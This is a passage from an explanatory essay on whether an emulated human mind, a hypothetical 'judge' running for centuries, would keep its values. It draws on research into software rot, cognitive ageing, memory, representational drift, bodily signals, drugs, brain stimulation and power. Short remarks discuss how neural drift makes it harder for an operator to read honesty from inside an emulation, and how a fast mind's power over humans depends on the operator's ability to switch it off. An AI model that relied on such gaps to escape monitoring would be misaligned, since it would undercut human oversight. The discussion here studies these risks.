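Lemire rejects the first step. Lemire thinks constant revision has made the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, more flexible. The kernel began as one student's tool for a particular kind of personal computer. It has grown to over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and it runs phones and much of the internet. Programmers keep it flexible by dividing the code into modules, so a sound fault, for instance, usually lies in a few thousand lines that they can repair without touching the rest. The brain is partly modular too, since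 a stroke can take away a person's ability to read and leave most other abilities intact.

Hanson replies that programs like Linux last because their core architecture happens to suit a problem that hardly changes. When the problem changes enough, people start again with a new program. If he is right, an emulation's useful life depends on its job. An emulated judge who applies settled principles to new disputes might stay useful far longer than an emulated scientist whose field overturns its theories every thirty years.

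Software rot can also be hard to tell from neglect. A reader of Overcoming Bias ran an office email system for about ten years, during which engineers replaced its hardware and operating system. The product held up because somebody paid for the upkeep, and it died when its maker stopped investing. Hanson still maintains, in the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), that restructuring a program only delays its end.

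Even if restructuring works indefinitely for software, it may not help an emulation. The Linux programmers can read their code, but Hanson assumes that nobody will be able to read a brain that way, so the mind would have to restructure itself. People do this to some extent. After Lemire learned a better way to test whether a number divides by seven, the old method faded from memory.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that brains are more like artificial neural networks than hand-written programs. A small change often breaks a program, but a network can move from one task to another through many small changes and still work after each one. Hanson doubted that this would protect networks facing truly complex problems.

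Later experiments partly support him. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, when it did about as well as a much simpler model. The network had no tissue to wear out, so the training itself had reduced its ability to learn. The researchers found that they could remedy this by repeatedly resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. Doing the same to the judge might keep her mind supple, but it could also erase her memory of a promise she had not needed to recall for a century.

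Hanson allows one exception to rot. Some generalist species have kept adapting for many millions of years, although every individual ages. A yeast biologist who commented on the post at Overcoming Bias explains that a lineage survives if one of its many offspring is sound, while a single organism that keeps repairing itself must succeed every time. A single long-running emulation is in the same position as that organism.

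### What old age does to human thinking

Psychologists divide mental abilities into two broad classes, fluid and crystallised. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* defines fluid abilities as those that rely on processing, such as speed, memory and abstract reasoning. Crystallised abilities reflect acquired knowledge, including vocabulary, numeracy and professional expertise.

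According to *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence*, processing speed declines at a nearly constant rate from early adulthood, and losses in reasoning and memory accelerate with age, but vocabulary grows until people are in their sixties. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy* describes an analysis of 16 psychological capacities in which moral reasoning improved throughout adulthood. A judge relies heavily on knowledge and moral reasoning, so her work might decline later than a mathematician's.

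The pattern fits Hanson's picture of a mind that knows more but learns less easily. It fits tissue decay equally well, since the brain's grey matter shrinks over the same years. Incentives may also contribute. Lemire points out that people who already earn a living from what they know gain little by learning a new trade, and someone of 60 has fewer years left to benefit from it than someone of 25. An emulation that expected to live for centuries would have more reason to retrain.

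Fluid abilities also tend to decline together. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* cites longitudinal research in which one general factor accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in how much people's scores on any given ability changed. A shared cause such as failing circulation could produce this, but *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* notes that many separate causes would also look like one factor if they tended to occur in the same people.

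The psychologist Timothy Salthouse attributes most of the decline to a general slowing of thought. *Recognition memory across the lifespan* explains that, in his account, slowing does harm in two ways. A listener who needs all the available time to take in a sentence has none left to consider what it implies. Slow thinking also reduces how much a person can hold in mind at once, because early results fade before later ones arrive.

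If an emulation slowed down in this way, faster hardware would solve only part of the problem. It would give the judge more time to think between a lawyer's sentences. But it would speed up her thinking and the fading of her half-finished thoughts equally, so a chain of reasoning that was too long for her before would still be too long.

### Is an older mind just a fuller one?

Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* that much of what looks like decline in older people results from knowing more. They trained computer models of word learning on different amounts of text. The models trained on more text responded to words more slowly, as older people do, although nothing in them had deteriorated. The researchers also looked at a memory test in which people learn pairs of words. Older people do fairly well with related pairs, such as "baby" and "cries",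 and much worse with unrelated ones, such as "obey" and "inch". On this account, decades of reading have taught them that "obey" does not predict "inch", and they have to overcome that lesson before they can learn the pair.

*Prediction in the Aging Brain* partly supports this, reporting that older adults have more trouble with new combinations of items than with single familiar ones, and that old associations get in the way of new ones. An emulation would inherit this difficulty, which could worsen with every century.

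Several findings suggest that a fuller memory is not the whole explanation. Older people are slower even at pressing a button when a light comes on, which requires hardly any knowledge. Among people of the same age, those with larger vocabularies tend to do better on other mental tests, although that explanation implies that knowing more words should slow them down. *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory* describes a rival account in which older people keep their knowledge but lose some control over retrieving it. On this account, a name they can't recall comes back with a hint or a little more time.

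How quickly a growing memory would slow the judge also depends on how the brain searches it. If search time rose in proportion to the number of memories, ten times as many would take ten times as long. If it rose with the logarithm, as in many computer indexes, going from a million memories to ten million would add only a sixth to the search time. Lemire thinks people rely on a few useful rules rather than searching everything they know, and that the rest fades.

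How far an emulation's intelligence would decline over centuries depends heavily on how much of the human decline comes from learning. A commenter on Hanson's blog put the average loss of fluid intelligence at 5 IQ points per decade. If learning caused all of it and the loss continued at the same rate, an emulation would lose 50 points in its first century and soon be incapable of work. If learning caused a tenth, it would lose 15 points over three centuries, enough to take someone from the top 2 per cent of the population to the top 16 per cent. The human data don't rule out a share of a tenth, or even zero.

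A rigid mind could be as trustworthy as a flexible one. If learning becomes harder, the judge's values may become harder to change too, which would slow drift. Hanson expects older emulations to lie less and commit fewer crimes, as older people do. But a judge who can't absorb new evidence can't correct her mistakes, and any prejudice she picked up in her first century might stay with her for good. Keeping her flexible would let her correct such errors, but would also leave her values open to change.

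### Five hundred years of memories

A brain stores memories largely in the strength of its synapses, the junctions between neurons. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus and found that they came in at least 26 distinguishable sizes. A choice among 26 options carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. With about 100 trillion synapses, a human brain would have room for

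10¹⁴ × 4.7 = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits

or about 59 terabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer approached the question from the other end in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). From the rates at which people take in and forget material in tests, he estimated that an adult retains around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Dividing one figure by the other suggests that the brain has room for 470,000 lifetimes.

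That conclusion is far too optimistic. Landauer estimated only what people could show they remembered, but synapses also support sight, movement and everything else a brain does. Memories also share synapses, so storing a new one can damage old ones long before the brain runs out of space. Fusi and Abbott (2007), in *Limits on the memory storage capacity of bounded synapses*, showed that this overwriting is rapid in standard models, because a synapse can grow only so strong or so weak. Giving each synapse more possible strengths helps less than one might expect. The judge would probably lose old memories as she gained new ones, as people already do, rather than reach a day when her memory was full.

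Old age does not seem to speed up forgetting very much. *Forgetting is comparable between healthy young and old people* cites studies that found similar rates of forgetting in young and old people over a day, a week and 27 weeks. Some other research disagrees, and older people clearly learn less in the first place. Some knowledge lasts for decades without practice. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people on the Spanish they had learned at school up to fifty years earlier. They lost much of it in the first three to six years, but the rest held steady for up to thirty years before declining again. The late decline could come from brain ageing, which an emulation would avoid, but it could also come from memories being slowly overwritten, which would still happen in an emulation.

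If the judge was scanned at 50, her biological life makes up a tenth of her experience by the time she is 500. She would probably remember a few events from it, mostly because she had retold them. Retelling preserves a memory but can alter it. Suppose that once a year she retells the story of the trial that taught her to distrust confessions, and each retelling has a 1 per cent chance of changing an important detail. After 450 years, the chance that the story is still accurate is .99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1 per cent.

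Her values might outlast the memories behind them. After a motorcycle accident, a Canadian patient known as K.C. could not recall any event from his life, and his personality had changed. In *Self-knowledge of an amnesic individual is represented abstractly* (1993), Endel Tulving reported that K.C. nonetheless described his new personality much as his mother did. Traits and self-knowledge evidently don't require remembered episodes. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols surveyed relatives of 248 people with degenerative brain diseases. Relatives' sense that a patient had become a different person depended far more on changes in moral character than on memory loss, so people can evidently lose much of their past and still seem like themselves to their families.

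Keeping promises depends more on memory than kindness does. The judge can stay kind after forgetting everyone who was kind to her, but she can't deliberately keep a promise she has forgotten making. She may also keep a rule after forgetting the reason for it. If she refuses to hear cases involving her friends but has forgotten the scandal that persuaded her, a clever argument for an exception may succeed where it would have failed in her first century. Written records would restore the facts, but it is less certain that she would feel bound by the promise of a woman she knew only from a file.

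### Neurons that change while skills stay the same

Even a lasting memory does not stay in the same neurons. Over days and weeks, which cells respond to a familiar place, smell or action gradually changes, although the animal behaves as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, but the term does not directly concern drift in values.

In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues recorded neurons in the part of the mouse brain that processes smells. They trained a computer program to identify odours from the neurons' activity on one day. When they applied it to the same mice 32 days later, it did little better than guessing. Smelling an odour every day slowed the change in how the neurons responded to it, but the effect wore off when the daily exposure stopped.

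A brain can tolerate drift in its responses if the relationships between them survive. If someone rotates a city map, every street has a new position on the table, but the route from the station to the court is the same. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which responses from different recording sessions correlate at only about .4 while their relative positions stay within narrow limits. Other parts of the brain still have to adjust as the signals they receive change.

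The amount of drift varies across brain areas and species. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) cites work on unstable neurons behind a stable learned behaviour, and work on a stable code in the hippocampus of flying bats. Some apparent drift in other animals may come from small changes in how they move.

Language models show something similar. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked 169 features of the Python programming language as a model trained on two trillion tokens (fragments of text). For 16 features whose grammar dictates what comes next, the model reached its best performance within the first 4 per cent of training, but the neurons responsible kept changing until the end. Removing the neurons that had mattered early on did no more detectable harm to the finished model than removing a random set.

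These results weaken one argument for value drift. An emulated judge's brain could change almost beyond recognition at the level of single neurons while her commitment to fairness stayed the same. The results don't show that her commitment would stay the same. A mouse that takes a wrong turn in a maze misses its reward, and this feedback can correct its brain as the neural code shifts. A model in training is also corrected at every step. But the judge's willingness to refuse a large bribe might go untested for two hundred years, with nothing to correct it if it began to weaken.

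*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) raises the possibility that drift in the neural code helps a brain make room for new memories and stay able to learn, although it could also be just a by-product of learning. If it does help, an emulation that froze its neural code to protect its values might grow rigid sooner.

Drift also limits what an operator can learn by looking inside an emulation. If he found the neurons most active when the judge told an awkward truth, he could not assume that the same neurons would indicate honesty fifty years later. He would have to keep finding the relevant neurons again by watching how she behaved, and this method would become less reliable if she had become less honest in the meantime.

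## Does a changed or missing body change personality?

People can lose nearly all feeling and movement in their bodies and remain recognisably themselves. Changes in brain chemistry can be more disruptive, and some drugs have turned careful people into compulsive gamblers. An emulation would have only the body its makers simulated for it. An error in simulating its hormones, or a decision to make it less tired, could change its character, perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice.

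### How the body reaches the brain

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. Nerves carry signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brain, some through the spinal cord and others through the vagus nerve, which bypasses it. These signals influence emotion as well as hunger and thirst. In mice, breathing drives a rhythm in the front of the brain that helps keep a frightened animal frozen but doesn't start the freezing (*Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*).

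Other signals travel in the blood. Hormones affect appetite, stress and sexual desire, and immune molecules cause much of the tiredness and low mood that come with an infection. Doctors used to treat hepatitis C with one of these molecules, interferon. Udina and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of the treatment and found that about a quarter of patients developed major depression within 24 weeks. Adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking hours, causes sleepiness, and caffeine works by blocking it.

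The skin, muscles and joints supply touch and posture. Posture probably has little influence on character. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported that holding expansive poses for a few minutes raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks, but they had only 42 participants. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200, the poses made people feel more powerful but didn't raise their testosterone or make them take more risks.

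### What an emulation would have to simulate

In their technical roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) assume that simulating the brain and some parts of the body can reproduce a person's behaviour. They distinguish an "adequate" body, which gives the brain enough signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels nearly the same as the original. Early emulations would need only an adequate body, though a mind that had to stay well for centuries might need something closer to a convincing one.

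An emulation could in principle control a robot instead, but not while running at high speed. If the judge ran at 1,000 times human speed, a robot arm that took one second to lift a cup would seem to her to take about 17 minutes, so she would need a virtual body in a virtual place.

Simulating the mechanics of that body looks manageable. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that about 600 muscles would take on the order of a hundred trillion calculations per second, far fewer than the brain would need. The spinal cord complicates this because it stores some learned control of movement. If engineers attached a generic cord to the judge's brain, she might spend subjective months almost paralysed while the two adapted to each other. At a speed-up of 1,000, three subjective months would take about two hours of real time.

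The body also supplies the brain with nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. A Gizmodo article on building a body for an uploaded mind adds the influence of microbes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that human metabolism involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds. They expect a model of body chemistry to be relatively simple, because the levels of most of these compounds change no faster than once a second.

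Chemistry inside the brain is harder to emulate. In 2008 researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and they were still discovering new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably needs to include all of these chemicals' interactions, because they affect mood, learning and perception. They would leave out the growth of new neurons only if the emulation needed to stay faithful for no more than a few days.

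Later work has added more slow processes. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point to genes that switch on and off with a neuron's activity and to chemical changes in its proteins. They warn that some biological processes may affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect without a specific test. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's 2025 workshop talk *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation*, relevant processes run on timescales from milliseconds to years.

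An operator could run a fast emulation for a week and see what it was like after nineteen subjective years. But the person it was copied from would be only a week older, so nobody could tell whether she would have changed in the same way over nineteen years.

### People who lose contact with their bodies

Spinal cord injuries cut off many of the signals between body and brain. For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 American veterans two to seventeen years after their injuries. Most said they felt less anger, fear and sexual excitement than before, and those with higher injuries tended to report a greater loss. One man who dropped a cigarette in bed and struggled to reach it was surprised to feel no fear. But 23 of the 25 had become more sentimental, and might cry at a film or when saying goodbye.

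Hohmann was a paraplegic himself, which probably made the men more candid. An earlier interviewer had found few changes in some of the same patients, who later explained that they hadn't wanted him to think them odd. But Hohmann expected to find dulled emotion, and the men may have picked up on that. They had also aged by a median of 11 years, and many people grow calmer with age anyway.

*Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues, 1991) repeated the study with 37 patients and found no general dulling of emotion. Trained interviewers asked each patient to recall two similar frightening experiences, one from before the injury and one from after, and to say which statements on a list applied to each. Among the 23 patients who could recall such a pair, the average score for fearful thoughts and urges rose from 10.8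 to 13.1, while the average for bodily symptoms stayed at 7.6. The patients also rated changes in five emotions on 20 scales, and 18 of the averages pointed towards stronger emotion.

Fresher memories could explain some of the increase, and disabled people may have more to fear. The patients also had less severe injuries on average than Hohmann's, since some had only partial damage. But among the 14 with neck injuries, who had lost the most, 16 of the 20 averages still showed stronger emotion.

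Reviewers still disagree about how much spinal injuries dull emotion. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* cites several studies in which people with high spinal injuries felt less anxiety or less intense emotion. *Pure Autonomic Failure*, a page of notes to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, concludes that spinal injuries reduce the intensity of feeling very little. An experiment discussed in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) may partly reconcile these views. People with complete injuries had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes, but recognised emotions in other people's faces normally.

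Pure autonomic failure, a rare disease, provides another test. It destroys the nerves that control automatic responses such as a racing heart, usually from middle age onwards. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (Critchley, Mathias and Dolan, 2001) found only subtle impairments in patients' emotional responses. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (Heims, Critchley and colleagues, 2004) found that patients did as well as healthy people on a gambling task that tests decision-making, on reading facial expressions and on working out what others were thinking. The patients did worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

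The loss may matter more for sympathy. According to *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration*, patients with autonomic failure score lower on a questionnaire about emotional empathy. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites evidence that people with spinal injuries rely more on reasoning about others' feelings than on sharing them. An emulated judge with a poorly simulated heartbeat might therefore understand a defendant's fear without being moved by it. This could make her fairer or more callous, depending on how much of her kindness had come from sharing people's feelings.

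Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually because of damage to the brainstem. Most can communicate only by moving their eyes or blinking. Bruno and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take a survey, and 91 replied. Of the 65 whose answers they analysed, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier. The unhappiest patients may have been the least likely to reply. Nizzi and colleagues (2012) asked 44 patients about their sense of identity and found that most felt they were still the same person.

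A few people lose the sense of where their limbs are. Ian Waterman lost touch and position sense below the neck at 19, after an infection. The neurologist Jonathan Cole describes in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991) how Waterman taught himself to walk again by watching his legs, and later held a job. Oliver Sacks wrote in 1985 about a woman with a similar loss who kept feeling that her body was dead and did not belong to her. Two cases aren't enough to tell which reaction is more typical, but a newly started emulation might have either.

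### Hormones and drugs

Changes in chemistry can affect character more than the loss of signals does, although popular ideas about hormones often exaggerate their effects. Nadler and colleagues (2019) gave testosterone or a placebo to 643 men in two trials and found that a single dose made no difference to how well they could read emotions from photographs of eyes. Larger doses over a longer period do affect some people. Pope and colleagues (2000) gave healthy men weekly injections of testosterone for six weeks, at doses similar to those taken by athletes who abuse steroids. Of the 50 men who finished, 42 showed little psychological change, six became mildly manic and two became markedly manic.

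Depression is also more common in men whose prostate cancer treatment suppresses testosterone. Nead and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of these men and found a risk 41 per cent higher than in comparison patients, though more serious illness could explain some of the difference.

Anti-inflammatory steroids such as prednisone are a different class of drug, and their psychiatric effects depend strongly on the dose. The Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program (1972) monitored hospital patients taking prednisone and found psychiatric reactions in 1.3 per cent of those on 40 milligrams a day or less and 18.4 per cent of those on more than 80. If the brain responds to simulated hormones in the same way, a small error in hormone levels might harm very few emulations, while a larger error might harm many.

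Drugs for Parkinson's disease give the clearest examples of altered motivation. The disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward, and drugs called dopamine agonists imitate it. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or binge eating in 17 per cent of those on an agonist, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The disease itself seems to have the opposite effect. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, cite research linking it to caution, industriousness and low impulsivity, and note that patients can become apathetic when doctors reduce their medication.

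A man who gambles away his savings on one of these drugs may still love his family and be horrified by what he has done. In that case the drug has changed his desires and conduct but not yet his values. Patients often recover when doctors lower the dose or switch drugs, usually within a few years of starting the original drug. If the judge had the same compulsion for a century, she might find it easier to change her principles than to keep violating them.

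### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to part of the brain. It is an established treatment for the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. The usual target lies close to circuits involved in emotion and self-control, so stimulation could plausibly affect personality. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions patients who became hypersexual and others who became more apathetic.

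Such cases attracted much comment but little measurement. Of 77 publications in the review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were opinion pieces or reviews and only two reported original quantitative data. Wilt and colleagues found little evidence that patients' broad traits change after surgery. But they found only one randomised trial, and most of the other studies were too small to detect modest effects.

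Some studies report changes for the worse. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 40 patients described themselves as less persistent after three months of stimulation, and their relatives thought they acted with less forethought. The study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease or of lower doses of medication.

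Before surgery, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked each patient to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour, kindness or determination. The patient and a partner, relative or friend then rated how strongly the patient showed each one, before surgery and again six and twelve months later. All three assessments were available for 49 patients. At six months, 23 of them had improved substantially on at least one characteristic and four had declined, with five declines in all.

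Even those five declines may be due to chance. The patients' average ratings at six and twelve months correlated at .83. If ratings of single characteristics were equally reliable, chance would produce about six declines of that size among 147 ratings. The 38 improvements are harder to attribute to chance, although relief at being able to move again may have made everyone rate more generously. This study also lacked a comparison group, and it shared some authors with the earlier review.

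Part of the dispute is about how to define personality. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a definition broad enough to include sensation and movement, so that even successfully treating a tremor changes personality. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, add that better trials might still not show whether stimulation changes personality directly. A patient might become more confident because of the electrical pulses, or because she can hold a cup of coffee in public again.

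An operator needs to know about rare cases as well as averages, because a single reckless judge could do a lot of damage. If stimulation made one patient in fifty reckless, a study of 49 people could easily miss it.

### Can values survive without a body?

The strong version of the embodied-mind view holds that thinking and caring are activities of a whole living body, so a person's values can't survive without one. This view draws on a theory of emotion that William James proposed in the 1880s. *Embodied affectivity* summarises the theory as saying that our fear of a lion is the feeling of shivering, not the cause of the shivering. If concern for others is also partly a bodily feeling, a mind without a body would eventually lose the ability to care about them.

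In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) considers it a major weakness of bodily theories of emotion that they don't explain why some events make us run and others don't. Something must evaluate a lion as dangerous before the body reacts. If the brain does this, an accurate copy of the brain should keep these evaluations, and with them much of what a person values.

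A defender of embodiment can answer that people learn those evaluations by having bodies that get hurt. The judge knows why a freezing cell is cruel because she has been cold. After two hundred years without feeling cold, she might still rule correctly on prison conditions but no longer see why they matter.

The opposing view is that a stable virtual body would be enough to preserve personality. If the judge's virtual skin sends her brain the same signals as real skin, her brain should respond the same way, because an emulation copies the brain's causal workings. The virtual body need not be perfect, since people adjust to paralysis, amputation and old age.

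The evidence from these patients counts against the strong view, at least over decades. Large losses of sensation or movement did not generally destroy their sense of self, their ability to make decisions or their relationships. But few of the studies measured values directly, and every patient still received some signals from a living body.

| Condition | What the patient loses | What usually remains |
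|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal injury in the neck | Feeling and movement below the injury | Face, vagus nerve, hormones |
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic responses such as a racing heart | Touch, movement, hormones |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement | Touch, organ signals, hormones |
| Waterman's condition | Touch and position sense below the neck | Pain, temperature, organ signals, hormones |

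A normal body had also shaped these patients' brains for years before the illness. Heims and colleagues suggest that habits formed before the disease may protect people with autonomic failure, perhaps because the brain can imagine a bodily response that no longer occurs. An emulated judge would start with the same protection. But if her brain relies on remembered bodily feelings, those memories could fade over centuries like any others.

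The comparison with drugs suggests that wrong signals are more dangerous than missing ones. Hormones still reached the brain in all four conditions in the table. Engineers who wanted to preserve the judge's character should therefore probably worry more about simulating her hormones correctly than about making her joints move realistically.

Her virtual body's appearance might matter as well. Yee and Bailenson (2007) found that people with taller avatars negotiated more aggressively. Ratan and colleagues (2020) combined 46 such experiments in a meta-analysis and found that avatars had a small-to-medium effect on behaviour. The experiments usually lasted minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or wear off if someone kept the same avatar for a century. Giving the judge her own face and height would avoid the problem, unless she chose to change them.

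### A small error for three hundred years

Suppose a fault in the judge's simulated stress hormones makes her 0.01 standard deviations more irritable every year. Nobody could detect this in her first year. If nothing counteracts it, the change adds up to three standard deviations after 300 years. She was two standard deviations more patient than average when she was scanned, so she would end up one standard deviation less patient than average.

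If something does pull her back, the same fault does much less harm. Suppose that she loses 2.5 per cent of any departure from her usual temperament each year, the rate used earlier to illustrate a plateau. Her irritability stops growing when each year's loss equals each year's gain:

0.01 ÷ 0.025 = 0.4 standard deviations

Random errors matter less because they partly cancel out. If the fault pushed her temper up or down at random by 0.01 standard deviations each year, the typical net change after 300 years would be 0.01 × √300, or about 0.17 standard deviations, even with nothing to pull her back.

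The brain may also adapt to a constant error, much as regular coffee drinkers become less sensitive to caffeine. But a century of excess irritability could leave the judge with habits and grudges that correcting her hormones would not remove.

Constant errors could also come from the arithmetic. Linssen and Koene explain that a simulation advances in small steps of time and stores its numbers with limited precision. Some brain models use only eight bits per number, which allows 256 values. If the software stores the strength of a connection this way and rounds to the nearest value, any change smaller than half the gap between values disappears. Such an emulation would learn from shocks but not from faint, repeated experiences, such as the small courtesies that gradually build trust in a colleague. Linssen and Koene also warn that small effects can interact and become large.

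Comparing two copies of the judge would not reveal a fault in the software they shared, because both would drift in the same direction.

### Adjustable mood, fatigue and appetite

Operators could also change the body's signals on purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom mention simulated drugs and virtual brain implants, which they think could work without side effects. These may avoid physical side effects such as infection or liver damage, but a simulated dopamine agonist would act on the same reward circuits as a real one and might cause the same compulsions.

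Removing the judge's hunger looks harmless because an emulation doesn't need food. She might be glad to lose it, though she could miss having meals with friends. Fatigue is more tempting to remove, because eliminating eight hours of sleep a day would give her 50% more waking hours. Employers would have a financial reason to ask for this. But blocking adenosine would remove only the feeling of sleepiness. If her brain also needs sleep to consolidate memories, her work would suffer even though she felt alert.

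Adjusting mood is riskier still. Suppose the judge finds it distressing to send people to prison, and that this distress may be part of why she rechecks the evidence. If she turned it down by 5 per cent each year, only about a tenth would remain after 45 years (.95⁴⁵ ≈ .10). She might approve of every adjustment, but each time she would be a little less troubled by prison than when she approved the last one.

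Brain stimulation already raises this problem. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator relieved his symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With the device off, he could think clearly but was severely disabled. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. An operator could do something similar by restoring the judge's original settings before asking whether she accepted the new ones. This would be less reliable after a century, because restoring her mood would not undo what her brain had learned under different settings.

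Newer stimulators adjust themselves in response to brain activity. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about personality or identity. One feared that someone could change a patient's personality "either inadvertently or maliciously". Others worried about patients who don't recognise that their mental state is impairing them. An emulation would be easier to alter than these patients because an operator could reach every part of its brain without surgery. Locking the judge's settings on the day of her scan would protect her from gradual tampering, but would also prevent anyone from repairing a fault in her hormones found later.

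## Does long-held power change character?

Power makes some people more selfish within minutes, at least when they gain from it and nobody can punish them. It is much harder to establish whether decades of power change someone's character, because people who hold power that long have usually sought it, fought to keep it and grown old while holding it. A fast emulation could also have an advantage no human ruler has had, because nobody outside could keep up with it.

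### What speed would buy

Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will. Thinking faster than humans would give an emulated mind some of those means. Suppose the emulated judge runs at 1,000 times human speed and is negotiating with a human minister. If the minister takes a weekend to consider her offer, she has more than five years to study his record and prepare for every reply he might make. She would seem brilliant to him even if she were no cleverer than on the day of her scan.

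The judge would become wealthy only if hardware became cheap. At the LessWrong memo's prices, $40,000 buys about five subjective hours, so she would have to earn $8,000 an hour to break even. If costs fell a thousandfold and she charged $200 an hour for an ordinary working year, she would take in about $400 million per calendar year before costs, as long as few other emulations competed with her. She could also put a copy of herself in every office of a ministry.

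AISafety.info's worry about power applies even if the operators choose a thoroughly decent person, because having power might change her. But although the judge could outthink a government, her operator could switch her off, so her power would depend on how much he let her do and whether she could persuade him to allow more.

### Why power might corrupt

The best-known theory, which the psychologist Dacher Keltner and two colleagues published in 2003, is that power makes people less inhibited. People with little power have to watch for threats, because others can punish them. Those with a lot of power can get what they want and have less to fear from giving offence, so they notice rewards more, feel better and act more freely on generous impulses as well as selfish ones.

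In *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) tested the theory that power makes people bolder and powerlessness makes them more cautious. They found good support for it across 813 samples totalling 269,534 people, though power was linked to boldness more strongly than powerlessness was to caution. Power also seemed to affect behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thinking. In Arizona State University's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey says that power is linked to more helping but also to more aggression and sexual harassment. The associations from real workplaces can't show whether power made people bolder or bolder people got promoted.

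Other psychologists think power mainly reveals character. A person with a boss and a reputation to protect may behave well for reasons that have little to do with her values, and power removes those reasons. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues) cites two earlier findings that fit this view. Chen and colleagues (2001) found that power brought out selfishness more in people who think of relationships as an exchange of favours than in people who respond to others' needs. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power brought out selfishness in people with a weak moral identity, meaning being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves.

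Power may also strengthen whatever thoughts a person has at the time. Lamprinakos and colleagues reported in 2024 that power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on which thoughts it made people more confident in. The psychologist Ana Guinote similarly argues that power leads people to pursue whichever goals their character and situation make most prominent.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation. A man who asks his tribe to make him chief so that he can have more wives and more meat will find few supporters, and he may fail to hide that motive because people are imperfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured men who sincerely believed, before they had power, that the old chief was corrupt and that they would rule for everyone's good. Once in charge, without having secretly planned it, they would have found privilege pleasant and well deserved,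 and they would have left more descendants.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky calls this tendency "a specific biological adaptation" and concludes that a benevolent AI designed from scratch would not develop it spontaneously. That conclusion doesn't apply to a faithful emulation, which would have the same circuits as its source. It may not apply to an imitation either, because an imitation learns from human behaviour, including that of people with power. Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the tendency. He describes feeling a surge of pleasure at the thought of writing a one-sided article about someone who couldn't answer back, recognising it as an example of the tendency, and waiting a few minutes for it to pass.

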